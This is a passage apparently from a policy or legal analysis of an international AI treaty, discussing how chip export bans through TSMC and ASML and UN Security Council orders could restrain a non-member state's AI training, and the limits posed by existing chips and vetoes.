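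Conditions on chips would work much like the port bans and import rules in fisheries. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands can bar both companies from selling to C without claiming any authority over C's territory.

However, an export ban would not remove the chips that C already has, and better methods would make those chips more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, C could train steadily more capable models on its existing chips without buying anything from the members.

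If the UN Security Council decides that C's training run threatens international peace, it can order C to stop, which the treaty cannot do. C's duty to obey would come from its UN membership. The Council has already gone beyond particular disputes, when its Resolution 1540 in 2004 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, whichever weapons treaties they had joined. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions on the country even though it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea continued its weapons programme.

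Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order. In the model treaty, the United States and China would presumably vote for it, but Britain, France or Russia could still block it. If C were one of those three, it could veto the order against itself, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to enforcement measures. If C had no veto, a permanent member might still veto the order to protect it.
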